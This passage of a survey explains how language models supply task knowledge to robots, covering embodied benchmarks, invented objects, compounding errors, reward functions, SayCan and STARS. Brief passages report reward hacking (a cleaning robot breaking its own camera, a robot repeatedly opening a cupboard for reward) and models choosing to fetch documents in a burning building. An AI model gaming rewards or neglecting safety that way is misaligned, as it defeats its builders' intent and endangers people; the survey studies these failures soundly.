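Models also have trouble knowing when to stop. *SpatialWorld* (2026) tested models on 609 simulated tasks in homes, streets and cities. GPT-5 completed 12.8% of them and the newer GPT-5.4 only 6.6%, mainly because GPT-5.4 tended to end a task before checking that it had met the goal. In the mug example, a model that stops early could leave the cupboard door open.

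### Preconditions and effects

Li and colleagues tested each model's knowledge of actions by giving it the names of the actions a task needed and asking for their preconditions and effects in PDDL. They compared the answers with experts' definitions. Models tended to leave object states out of the preconditions and include too many in the effects. Models also did poorly on object states in the 2023 study by Ocker and colleagues.

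Relations such as holding were especially hard in VirtualHome. The seven models with detailed results had an F1 of 3% to 12% on them, compared with 53% to 84% in BEHAVIOR. The gap suggests that VirtualHome's conventions are part of the problem, since both are household simulators and holding a toothbrush means nearly the same thing in each.

A second measure, which gives much higher scores, counts a set of action definitions as successful if a planner can use it to find any plan that reaches the goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91% on this measure in VirtualHome, although its definitions matched the experts' with an F1 of only 45%. However, a plan found this way may not work in reality. If a model leaves out the condition that the hand must be empty before the cupboard can open, the planner may return a plan that picks up the mug first, and the test counts it as a success.

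The winning team's near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the original benchmark had only 33 action definitions for VirtualHome and 30 for BEHAVIOR, which a model can learn as a short list. A robot with a different gripper or set of skills would need different definitions.

### Objects that are not there

Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether models name objects that the scene doesn't contain. They altered tasks from Embodied Agent Interface so that the instruction and the scene disagreed, which gave 2,574 prompts, and tested 12 models. The prompt listed the objects in the scene, and the model had to write a formal goal. The researchers made four kinds of change:

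- adding a missing object to the instruction as a distraction
- removing an object that the task needed
- giving the scene's objects different names, such as "pail" for "bucket"
- replacing the whole scene with an unrelated one

The table gives, for VirtualHome, the percentage of objects in each model's answers that were not on the list.

| Model | Unaltered | Distraction | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | Unrelated scene |
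|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The larger models rarely invented anything on ordinary tasks, but they did so more often when the task was impossible and the right answer was to give no goal. In scenes unrelated to the task, GPT-4o mentioned 61% of the missing objects it could have mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented about twice as many objects with reasoning switched on (36.0%) as with it off (18.4%).

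The errors in the column for renamed objects are less worrying. A model that writes "bucket" when the list has "pail" has identified the right object but used the wrong word. The robot's program might still reject the answer, but a list of synonyms could fix that.

Models also added missing objects that usually go with the task. When the researchers removed both the soap and the washing machine from a laundry task, models tended to put the washing machine back in their answers but not the soap. Telling a model exactly which objects it had invented and asking it to try again reduced the errors but left many. In the unrelated scenes, the share fell from 38.5% to 17.2% for Llama 3 8B, but only from 52.6% to 38.2% for Gemma 2 9B.

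An answer can also be wrong even when every object it names is present. Asked to turn on a washing machine in a room without one, a model turned on the shower. Another model, told to pick up a cat that wasn't there, picked up some clothes. If the robot's kitchen had no cupboard, a model might send the mug to the fridge. Comparing the answer with a list of visible objects would not catch this kind of mistake.

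### Physical hazards

The text part of ASIMOV-2.0 has 319 scenarios based on reports from US hospital emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model chooses the most likely injury from four options, then assesses how severe it could be and whether a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would reduce the risk.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average. The top models were less accurate at judging actions, reaching 74% on the effect of an action and 66% on how severe the remaining risk was. A robot depends more on these two judgements because it has to choose what to do.

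Recognising danger on video was also harder. Across 287 short generated videos, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower than on the text scenarios for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller drop, perhaps partly because Google DeepMind's researchers used Gemini to write the scenarios and another Google model to generate the videos.

A model that picks the right injury from a list may still cause that injury when it carries out a task. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues) tested 16 vision-language models on household tasks in a simulator, using 161 scenarios that contained 388 risks. Some risks required a precaution before a step, such as wiping a stained plate before putting an apple on it, and others required one afterwards, such as turning off the stove. A program checked whether the model took each precaution at the right time, because wiping the plate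 after the apple has touched it can leave the same final state as wiping it before.

The researchers tried three prompts. The first gave a general reminder to consider hazards, the second told the model to list the risks before planning, and the third stated the exact safety conditions. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed, then the percentage completed safely.

| Model | General reminder | List risks first | Exact conditions |
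|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 / 33.8 | 53.8 / 33.8 | 76.3 / 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 / 42.5 | 75.0 / 52.5 | 66.2 / 58.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 / 38.8 | 56.3 / 33.8 | 83.8 / 66.3 |

With only a general reminder, GPT-4o completed most tasks but did so safely in about a third of cases. It took 81.5% of the precautions due after a step but only 16.7% of those due before one. When the prompt stated the safety conditions, it took 94.1% of the precautions due before a step. The models could mostly follow a safety rule they were given but often failed to identify, unprompted, when one applied.

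Newer models don't always handle danger better than older ones. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked models which way to go in a burning building. The harder version also mentioned important thesis documents elsewhere in the building. Across 100 runs, GPT-5 and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the exit. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in 67% of runs and headed for the documents in 32%. Because this was a single scenario, the result is better read as a caution about relying on averages than as a ranking of the models.

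### What the tests measure and miss

Most of these scores measure agreement with an answer key. In Embodied Agent Interface, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 69.6% of the goal conditions in VirtualHome's key, but only 21.7% of the conditions it gave were in the key. Some of the extra conditions are mistakes. For the goal of having a drink, GPT-4o listed an open freezer, and a robot that followed this would leave the freezer open. Other extra conditions may be reasonable results that the key's writers didn't include.

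Many tasks have more than one good answer. BEHAVIOR allows for some of these. If the task is to put two apples in two jars, either apple may go in either jar. But an answer key can include only the alternatives its writers thought of. If the key lists only a cupboard for the mug, an answer that hangs the mug on a hook counts as wrong, even in a home where the mugs hang on hooks.

ASIMOV-2.0 excludes items on which too few human raters agreed. This makes its answer key more trustworthy, but it also removes the unclear cases, where a robot would most need to ask someone.

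Text-only questions don't test perception. Embodied Agent Interface supplies an accurate list of objects and their states, while a real robot must infer these from its sensors. Text can also reveal the answer. In IS-Bench, adding a written description of the scene made models act more safely, probably because a phrase like "a plate covered with stains" identifies the hazard.

A model can also answer questions about a task correctly and still fail to do it. In *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), several smaller models answered a moderate share of the questions correctly but completed almost none of the 220 simulated tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 83% of them, still fewer than people did. Strong models can also struggle with unfamiliar physical work. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, a leading model of late 2026, operated a robot at a laboratory bench and completed 36% of 35 tasks. Failures there can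 come from measurement and control as well as from missing knowledge.

Finally, a model's training data may include the test items. VirtualHome dates from 2018, and its tasks are public. The competition's organisers guarded against this with 4,745 hidden instructions, but a model can still learn the style of the answer key. After training on compact prompts, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) completed 98% of the BEHAVIOR action-ordering tasks, which probably overstates its ability to plan household work. Test scores can therefore be too high because a model has been exposed to the test, or too low because it is unfamiliar with the test's conventions.

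### How small errors add up

Even a model that is nearly always right can fail at a long job. The kitchen in Kirk and colleagues' 2024 experiment held 35 objects. If the model gets the goal for each object right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the probability that all 35 goals are right is $p^{35}$. For $p = 0.98$, this is

$$0.98^{35} \approx 0.49$$

| Chance that each goal is right | Average number of wrong goals | Chance that all 35 are right |
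|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.5 | 2.5% |
| 95% | 1.75 | 17% |
| 98% | 0.7 | 49% |
| 99% | 0.35 | 70% |
| 99.9% | 0.035 | 97% |

With 98% accuracy on each object, the robot tidies the whole kitchen correctly about half the time. To do so in 95% of runs, it would need 99.85% accuracy on each object. How much a mistake matters depends on the job. A book on the wrong shelf is a small nuisance, but a dirty mug put away with the clean ones may mean washing them all again.

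The assumption that errors are independent often fails. If the model wrongly assumes that dishes on the counter are clean, it will probably put them all in the wrong place. Suppose the 35 objects form seven groups of five, and the model gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. With the same 98% accuracy, all the goals are right in $0.98^7$, or about 87%, of runs. The average number of errors is still 0.7, but any run with errors has at least five. A person could fix all five errors in a group with one correction.

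At 98% accuracy, the chance of a perfect run can be anywhere from 30% to 98%, depending on how the errors are related. It is 30% if no run has more than one error ($1 - 35 \times 0.02 = 0.30$), and 98% if the model gets either everything right or everything wrong in each run. One mistake can also cause others during execution. For example, if the robot can't put down the mug, it has no hand free for the next object.

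Runs in the same kitchen are not independent either. At temperature 0, the same prompt gives nearly the same answer every time, so a robot that puts the mug in the wrong place on Monday will probably do it again on Tuesday. The 49% is therefore the share of kitchens the robot gets right, rather than its chance of success on a given day in one of them.

Asking a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The competition's second-placed team used three model families partly for this reason. But a majority vote can't correct a mistake that every model makes, such as placing the chicken directly on the table.

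## Choosing what to ask for and in what form

A wrong answer from a language model does harm only if the robot relies on it, so one way to reduce errors is to ask the model for less. The kitchen agent that Kirk and colleagues tested in 2022 could find the right order of steps by search, and GPT-3 helped it mainly by suggesting goals. The form of the answer also determines how much the robot must already know and which mistakes a program can find before the robot moves.

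### Three routes from the model to the robot

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues described three ways to get task knowledge from a language model into an agent. A builder can collect the model's answers in a knowledge store for the robot to look up later. The robot can instead query the model whenever it finds a gap in its knowledge. Or a separate program can have the model write code or rules, then load them directly into the robot.

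A knowledge store is fast and reliable to read, and people can inspect it before the robot uses it. Robots that already consult databases need few changes to use one. But whoever fills the store has to guess what the robot will need to know. The entry "mugs go in the cupboard" would be right for the mug in the dish rack and wrong for the one on the table. When the store has no answer, the robot has to query the model anyway.

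A robot that queries a model at the moment of need can describe its surroundings and body and ask about a specific gap, such as a missing goal or an unfamiliar word. Kirk and colleagues chose this approach because they expected it to give more relevant answers. But the robot must be able to write the query, judge whether the reply is plausible and translate it into its own terms. Many large models run on remote servers, so each query takes time, usually costs money and fails without an internet connection.

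If the model writes code or rules directly into the robot, they can run without translation, but a mistake can also go straight into the part of the robot that acts. The process that produces the code also has to suit the robot's architecture. Kirk and colleagues expected a model trained on examples of an architecture's rules to do better than one that only sees examples in its prompt, because cognitive architectures work differently from ordinary programming languages.

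### The mug task in eight forms

Whichever route a builder picks, the model can express the same task in several forms. Two of the forms below are for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

| Form | Putting away the mug |
|---|---|
| Goal | Mug in cupboard, cupboard closed |
| List of steps | Open cupboard; pick up mug; put mug in cupboard; close cupboard |
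| Program | `if closed(cupboard): open(cupboard)`, then `pick_up(mug)`, `put_in(mug, cupboard)`, `close(cupboard)` |
| Reward function | 1 point if the mug is in the cupboard and the door is closed, otherwise 0 |
| Reward machine | 0.1 when the cupboard first opens, 0.1 when the mug is then inside, 1 when the door then closes on it |
| Hierarchy of subtasks | Put away mug: get access (open cupboard), move mug (pick up, put in), finish (close cupboard) |
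| If-then rule | If the mug is in the rack, the cupboard is closed and the hand is empty, propose opening the cupboard |
| Knowledge graph entries | Mug, usual place, cupboard; cupboard, can be opened, yes |

The next table compares what each form requires and how well it transfers. The changed kitchen has the same kinds of objects, but in different places or states.

| Form | What the robot must already have | In a changed kitchen | What a program can check first |
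|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Correct descriptions of its actions, and a planner | Usually still works | The objects exist and some plan reaches the goal |
| List of steps | A skill for each step | Can fail if the starting state differs | The robot knows each step; the order, if it has action descriptions |
| Program | Functions for sensing and acting | Handles the changes its code tests for | Syntax, missing functions, a trial run in simulation |
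| Reward function | A learning algorithm and usually a simulator | The function may carry over, but the robot may need retraining | Whether the code runs |
| Reward machine | The same, plus a detector for each event | Carries over if the stages still apply | Whether the final stage is reachable |
| Hierarchy of subtasks | Basic actions, and a program that expands subtasks | Familiar subtasks carry over | Whether every branch ends in a known action |
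| If-then rules | An architecture that runs rules | Each rule applies wherever its conditions hold | Syntax, a trial run |
| Knowledge graph entries | A planner or checker that uses them | General facts carry over, but locations go out of date | Unknown object types, contradictions |

None of these checks can show that the owner wants the mug in the cupboard.

### Goals and lists of steps

A goal usually transfers better than a list of steps because the robot can choose steps that suit the situation. Mininger and Laird (2018), in *Interactively Learning a Blend of Goal-Based and Procedural Tasks*, point out that an agent with a goal can search for actions to cope with different starting conditions and with problems along the way.

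The list for the mug assumes a closed cupboard and an empty hand. If the robot is already holding a spoon, it can't carry out the first step. If the mug slips from the gripper, the next step is to put down something the robot no longer holds. A robot that knows the goal can search for a new plan from the current state and would find that it has to pick up the mug again, but it needs correct descriptions of its actions to do this. A builder can write the descriptions and the goal in PDDL so that a standard planner can do the search.

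A goal cannot be reused when the desired result changes. If the robot applied the same goal to the mug on the table, it would put a dirty mug in the cupboard. Planning would not reveal the mistake, because the robot can reach the wrong goal as easily as the right one.

Mininger and Laird say that other methods are needed when a task is hard to express as a goal or when the agent doesn't know enough about its actions to plan. A robot that gives visitors a tour of a building may end up where it started, so a description of the final state would leave out the tour. A list of steps is also safer when the order matters but the final state doesn't show it, as with wiping a plate before putting food on it. Mininger and Laird's agent could learn goal-based tasks, step-based tasks and mixtures of the two from instructions.

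### Programs

A program can repeat actions, choose between them and calculate positions. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used OpenAI's code-writing model Codex to turn commands into Python programs for robots. The prompt lists the functions available on the robot, such as one that returns an object's position, and gives example commands, each written as a comment above the code that carries it out. If the new program calls a function that doesn't exist, the system prompts Codex to write it, and repeats this until every function is defined. On 37 robot-themed programming problems, generating the missing functions this way raised the larger Codex model's pass rate from 81% to 95%.

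Liang and colleagues also tested the system on a simulated arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls. The system completed 80% of multi-step tasks whose instructions and details were not in the prompt. A language model that planned in plain English completed 64%, and CLIPort, trained on 30,000 demonstrations, completed none. CLIPort did better on familiar tasks that required exact positions, completing 97% against the system's 89%.

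Before running a program, the system rejects import statements, certain special variables and calls to two Python functions that can run arbitrary code. This helps protect the computer but doesn't check what the arm will do. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell in advance whether a program is correct, and that the system assumes every instruction can be carried out.

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) added checks that run while the robot works. The program tests an action's preconditions and includes a recovery step in case a test fails. In one example, the program grabs some salmon, goes to the microwave, checks whether it is open and opens it if necessary. A one-armed robot couldn't open the microwave while holding the salmon. A check just before an action is too late if an earlier action has made the repair impossible.

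They tested ten household tasks in VirtualHome, running each one five times with GPT-3.

| Prompt | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|
| Program with comments and checks | 34% |
| Program with comments only | 28% |
| Program with checks only | 30% |
| Program with neither | 18% |
| Plain text | 0% |

With Codex, the full program prompt reached 40%. The zero for plain text may exaggerate the advantage of code, because a separate small model translated the text plans into simulator actions and may have made mistakes. Neither of the two tasks that needed more than ten steps ever succeeded.

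In two other simulated homes, the researchers changed only the list of objects in the prompt, and success was 56%. This shows only that the prompt transfers, since GPT-3 wrote new programs for each home. A finished program can also transfer. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026) describes work by Silver and colleagues in which language models wrote programs that solved new problems without querying the models again. But a program can handle only the changes it tests for. When an object was inside a cabinet, the programs in Singh and colleagues' study sometimes didn't open the cabinet first.

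### Robot programs in 2026

Newer models write better code, but they still depend on the functions available to them. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill. In the easiest version, the models had exact object positions and high-level functions designed by people. In the hardest, they had only basic functions, such as finding an object in an image or calculating the arm's joint angles, and no examples of how to use them.

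The models' average success fell as the researchers gave them less help. The researchers' own programs succeeded 88.5% of the time, and no model matched this in a single attempt at the hardest version. The comparison favours the researchers, who could debug their programs first. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) notes that high-level functions helped small models most, so they are especially useful for a robot that runs its model on board.

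Results improved when the models could run a program, read its output and write another. Also showing them camera images made results worse, but having a vision-language model describe the changes in words helped. Fu and colleagues built a system that used such descriptions, a library of reusable functions and several candidate programs at each turn. With only basic functions, it equalled or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks.

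They also compared this system with vision-language-action models, which learn to turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. The program-writing system did better with new instructions but still failed most of the time. When the instruction was changed so that the robot had to move a different object, it succeeded about 16% of the time, and the best of three trained models succeeded under 1% of the time. When the objects' positions were swapped, the trained model succeeded about 25% of the time and the program-writing system about 20%.

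In a larger test, *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight coding agents 456 difficult simulated tasks and let them choose whether to move the robot directly, write a program or train a controller. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 33.6% of the tasks with only the robot's sensors. On the 391 tasks that also had a version with full access to the simulator and unlimited restarts, it completed 77% in that version and 30% without those advantages.

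The agents' choices suggest when a program is useful. With full access, they wrote programs in 82% of the sampled attempts. With only sensors and the simulation paused while they reasoned, they moved the robot directly in 61% of attempts, looking at the result of each movement before choosing the next. When the simulation kept running, they wrote programs in 97% of attempts, since a model may be too slow to choose each movement.

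In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra some of the missing advantages one at a time. Its success rate rose from 28% to 45% with exact object positions and states, and to 53% with unlimited restarts, neither of which a robot has in a real kitchen. These gains fit the view in *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) that physical grounding is the main bottleneck, because code works with exact symbols while a robot has to deal with uncertain contact and imperfect calibration.

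### Reward functions and reward machines

Sometimes the hard part of a task is the movement, such as gripping a wet mug by the rim. A language model can write a reward function for the task, and reinforcement learning can then find the movement. *Eureka* (2023) automates this process:

1. The system gives the model a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, and asks for $K$ reward functions.
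2. It trains a controller with each function and scores the results using a separate measure of success.
3. It returns the best function and its results to the model, and asks for improved versions.

One round is often not enough, because the first functions may not run or may produce poor behaviour. After $N$ rounds, the system has tried $N \times K$ functions, which would take far too long on most physical robots. Somebody also has to define the measure of success, so the builder still needs to know what a good result looks like.

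A reward function can run without errors and still reward the wrong behaviour. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it detects no trash, so it could earn the reward by breaking its own camera. Builders often add smaller rewards for progress to speed up learning, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each one creates something new to exploit. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for putting the mug away and 0.1 every time it opens the cupboard. Opening the cupboard once and putting the mug away earns 1.1 points, but opening and closing the door 20 times earns 2.

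A reward machine can prevent this because it keeps track of the stage the robot has reached. It is an automaton, meaning a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them. If the machine is in stage $v$ and the robot's sensors detect event $l$, it moves to stage $\delta(v,l)$ and gives a reward of $\sigma(v,l)$. In the mug example, opening the cupboard gives a reward of 0.1 and moves the machine to the next stage, where opening it again gives no reward.

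In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to help a simulated car learn a reward machine. Their system, LARL-RM, prompts the model for the steps in turning right at an intersection and matches them to events the car can detect, such as a green light. It uses the matched steps to build a simpler automaton that predicts which sequences of events could earn a reward. The learning program then considers only reward machines that agree with these predictions.

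If the car earns a reward that the automaton ruled out, LARL-RM adds the sequence of events to the prompt and asks the model for a new automaton. After a fixed number of queries, it can continue without the model's advice. In two traffic scenarios, LARL-RM learned about 30% faster with the model than without it. Uncorrected wrong advice could slow learning, but Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues proved that, with long enough training episodes, the car almost surely learns the best behaviour even if the advice is bad.

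That guarantee relies on the environment giving the correct rewards. A traffic simulator can give them because its programmers have defined the destination. In the kitchen, somebody would still have to tell the robot when a mug is in the right place.

### Subtasks, rules and facts

A hierarchical task network breaks a task into smaller and smaller subtasks until only actions the robot can perform remain. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025) gives the example of a rescue mission that splits into searches of separate areas and ends in actions such as unloading a survivor from a drone. In a kitchen, the subtask of putting something in a closed container could be used for both the mug and the milk. Such hierarchies are also easy for people to read. *VAL* (2023) builds them from conversation, using a language model only for limited jobs such as working out which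 objects an instruction refers to. When users taught it in a video game, most could do so in language that felt natural to them.

In *L.E.A.R.N* (Smith and MacLellan, 2025), the language model has a larger role. It proposes worked solutions and, where necessary, new basic operations. The task network checks and organises them, and a person verifies the result instead of demonstrating the task. The system learned to solve quadratic equations faster and from fewer demonstrations than a version that used only the task network. However, equations are easier to verify than household tasks, because anyone can check a solution by substituting it back into the equation. A robot that can't tell a clean mug from a dirty one has no similar test.

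A builder whose robot runs on Soar could have the model write if-then rules for it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *NL2GenSym* on 100 puzzles that require measuring a given amount of water with unmarked jugs.

Gemini and Qwen models solved none of the puzzles when they wrote Soar rules without an example. With one example, they solved 55% and 66%. NL2GenSym raised this to 86% and 91% by retrieving Soar documentation and earlier solutions, running the rules in Soar, and having a second model suggest corrections based on the results. Removing the second model lowered the success rate by 23 percentage points, more than removing either the documentation or the earlier solutions did.

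The initial failures support Kirk and colleagues' view that Soar's rules are unfamiliar to language models, but repeated testing made up for much of that unfamiliarity without further training. The puzzles suit this method because the solver can try any move without breaking anything. A robot would need an accurate simulator to test its rules as freely.

A knowledge graph stores facts as connections between things, such as an onion and its location. In *AdaptBot*, Singh, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated robot two of these graphs, one of the current state and one of what the robot could do with each type of object. A language model proposes a plan, and a program checks it against both graphs. If the plan mentions a skillet but the kitchen has only a pan, the program can substitute the pan. It sends any remaining problems back to the model. If that fails, it prompts a person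 for help and adds any new facts to the graphs.

People rated the results for 30 recipes and 12 types of cleaning task. The table gives the average rating as a percentage, with cooking first and cleaning second.

| Sources | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 25.4 / 32.6 | 45.2 / 42.3 |
| Language model and graphs | 34.0 / 42.5 | 57.0 / 44.0 |
| Language model, graphs and person | 92.1 / 98.8 | 91.1 / 75.7 |

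The person's answers made by far the biggest difference, although the experiment assumed they were all accurate. GPT-3.5 overtook GPT-4o on cleaning, possibly because GPT-3.5's mistakes led to more questions. The graphs gained five new entries with GPT-3.5 but only one with GPT-4o, a mopping cloth, which raised GPT-4o's score by about 31 points.

AdaptBot's graphs are useful as a check partly because their facts don't come from the language model. A graph filled with the model's own answers would contain the model's mistakes, so a builder couldn't use it to catch them.

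### Matching the form to the robot

A robot can combine several forms. For the mug, it could get the goal from a language model, find the steps by search and look up the owner's preferred cupboard in a knowledge graph.

| If the robot or task has... | Ask the model for... |
|---|---|
| Reliable action descriptions and a planner | A goal |
| A required procedure, or a result that is hard to define | A list of steps |
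| Loops, counting or exact positions, and well-tested functions | A program |
| A difficult movement and a good simulator | A reward function |
| The same, with stages that must happen in order | A reward machine |
| Parts that recur in many other tasks | A hierarchy of subtasks |
| An architecture that runs on rules, and a safe place to test them | If-then rules |
| Many tasks that depend on the same facts about the home | Knowledge graph entries, which a person should confirm |

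## Checking answers against what the robot can understand, see and do

A robot already has much of the information it needs to test a language model's answer. Its program has a list of the words it can process, its camera detects nearby objects, and its developers have either recorded what it can grasp or open or trained that knowledge into it. Two systems from the early 2020s use this information differently. SayCan restricts the language model to skills the robot has and weights each one by the robot's chance of success. STARS lets the model propose goals freely and tests each proposal before the robot uses it.

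### Scoring each skill

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, in which a robot has a fixed set of skills with short labels such as "find a sponge". The language model scores these labels rather than writing the steps itself. It gives each label $\ell_\pi$ a probability $p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$ of being the right next step for the instruction $i$. This probability represents how useful the skill would be.

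A second score, $p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$, estimates the robot's chance of completing the skill from the current state $s$. Ahn and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for completing a skill and 0 for failing, so the expected reward is the same as the chance of success. SayCan then picks the skill with the highest product:

$$p(\ell_\pi \mid i) \times p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

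Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, and that a completed skill makes progress with the probability the language model assigned to it. After the robot carries out the chosen skill, SayCan adds that skill's label to the prompt and scores all the skills again, repeating this until "done" scores highest.

Suppose the robot is across the room from the dish rack and has to put the mug away.

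| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mug | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Go to the dish rack | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The language model ranks picking up the mug highest, but the robot can't reach it yet, so it goes to the rack first. There, its chance of picking up the mug rises and that skill can be chosen. The project website for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* shows a real case in which the model ranked "pick up the sponge" highest and the robot's scores changed the choice to "find a sponge".

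Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with Google's PaLM model on 101 instructions, using a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen and a mock-up of it. Three people judged whether the chosen skills would fulfil each instruction, and a plan counted as correct if at least two of them said it would. The table shows the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen. In the last column, the model wrote its own steps and a program matched them to the most similar skills, much as Huang and colleagues did in VirtualHome.

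| Instructions | SayCan | Without chance of success | Free text matched to skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% |
| 11 that depend on the state of the robot or kitchen | 64% | 18% | 36% |
| 15 that need many steps | 73% | 67% | 60% |
| 15 that spell out the action | 93% | 93% | 100% |

The robot's scores helped most when the right step depended on the current situation, for example when the robot was already holding the drink it had to deliver. They made no difference when the instruction spelled out what to do. Replacing the language model, PaLM, with an older one, FLAN, lowered the share of correct plans from 84% to 70%.

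A correct plan didn't always lead to a completed task. In the real kitchen, 81% of the robot's plans were correct, but it completed only 60% of the instructions. It completed 74% in the mock kitchen. Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the scores for the chance of success. On long tasks, the model often chose "done" too early, for example after bringing only one of two objects.

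### What a score for the next step misses

SayCan's product covers only the next skill. When the robot is standing at the dish rack, picking up the mug is useful and likely to succeed, so it scores well even if the cupboard is shut. The robot then can't open the cupboard because its only hand is full. The language model may still get the order right, but the scoring rule doesn't ensure this. In one run, the robot took a bag of rice chips out of a drawer, put it on the counter to free its hand, closed the drawer and picked the bag up again.

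The way a robot performs one skill can also affect the next. In *Text2Motion*, Lin, Agia and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that must pull a distant block closer with a hook. Many grips would successfully pick up the hook, but only some leave enough of it free to reach the block. Their system predicts the state after each skill in a sequence, chooses grips and positions that make the whole sequence likely to succeed, and checks that the predicted result meets the goal. It completed 82% of a set of tabletop tasks, compared with 13% for earlier methods that chose one skill at a time. Lin and colleagues designed these tasks to need long-range planning, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary fetching.

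*SayCanPay* (2023) keeps SayCan's two scores and adds a third, an estimate of how much an action will help later. It can also compare sequences of actions instead of committing to the best next action.

Looking further ahead doesn't remove SayCan's other limits. The robot can do only what is on its list of skills, and adding a skill doesn't mean the robot will perform it reliably. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for using a drawer, all 21 test plans were correct, but the robot completed only a third of them. SayCan also has no good way to respond when a skill with a high score fails. Neither score reflects what a particular user wants, so putting a dirty mug in the cupboard could score well on both.

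### How STARS tests a goal before using it

Kirk and colleagues designed STARS (Search Tree, Analyze and Repair, and Selection) for the agent in the simulated kitchen. It gets only goals from the language model, since the agent finds the steps by search. The prompt follows the usual template, ending here with the mug in the dish rack.

STARS first collects a wide range of possible goals using beam search, which follows several likely continuations of a text at once. The earlier version of the agent raised the temperature instead, which produced many duplicates and answers in the wrong format. GPT-3's top answer was that the mug should be in the dishwasher and the dishwasher should be turned on. When it named the place, the first part of "dishwasher" had a probability of 48%, "cup" 27% and "cabinet" 21%.

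Wherever GPT-3's first choice has a probability below 90%, the program goes back to that point, tries each alternative above 5%, and has GPT-3 finish the sentence. The branch that began with "cup" became "cupboard and the cupboard is closed". The new sentences can branch again, within limits that keep the tree from growing too large. For the mug, the search produced 13 goals.

The agent then simulates what would happen if it used each goal. It processes the sentence as if a person had said it, looks for an object to match each noun, and checks whether the objects have the properties that the goal requires.

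| Result of the check | Goals for the mug |
|---|---|
| Viable | In the cupboard; in the cupboard with it closed; in the dishwasher; in the dishwasher with it closed |
| Sentence not understood | In the dishwasher with it on; in the dishwasher with it turned on; in the dish rack with the rack tidy; in the dish rack with the rack clean |
| Unknown word | In the dishwasher with it "started" |
| Object not found | In the cabinet with the cabinet closed |
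| Impossible for the object | In the cupboard with the rack empty; in the rack with the rack empty; in the rack with the rack in the cupboard |

One of the faulty goals had the mug in the dish rack and the rack itself in the cupboard. The agent could process the sentence, and it could see a mug, a rack and a cupboard. But to reach the goal it would have to pick up the rack, and its knowledge of objects doesn't list racks as grabbable. It therefore sent GPT-3 a repair prompt with these parts:

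1. a worked example about a package, in which someone rejects a goal because "Shelf is not grabbable" and a corrected goal follows
2. the original request about the mug
3. the faulty goal
4. the objection "No. Rack is not grabbable."

GPT-3 now had to continue with a new goal. Another beam search returned two goals, the mug in the dish rack and the mug in the cupboard. Neither involves moving the rack, so the repair removed the fault. However, the agent already had the cupboard goal, and the dish rack goal would leave the mug where it was.

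The agent has similar repair prompts for unknown words and missing objects, but none for sentences it can't process at all. It also checks the repaired goals and can try to repair them once more. For the mug, the other repairs were no more useful. In response to "Cannot see a cabinet", GPT-3 suggested a drawer and a sink full of water, although "cabinet" was another word for the cupboard. In response to "Unknown word started", it only repeated goals that the agent already had.

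Six viable goals remained. Leaving the mug in the dish rack, one of the goals that repair had added, ranked highest by GPT-3's probabilities. STARS instead makes the final choice by giving GPT-4 the options as a numbered list and asking for the most reasonable one. GPT-4 correctly chose the goal of having the mug in the cupboard with the door closed.

If a person is available, the agent asks them whether GPT-4 has chosen the right goal. If they say no, the agent removes that option and GPT-4 chooses again from the rest. The person has to describe the goal only after rejecting five suggestions or all the available ones.

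### What each part of STARS contributed

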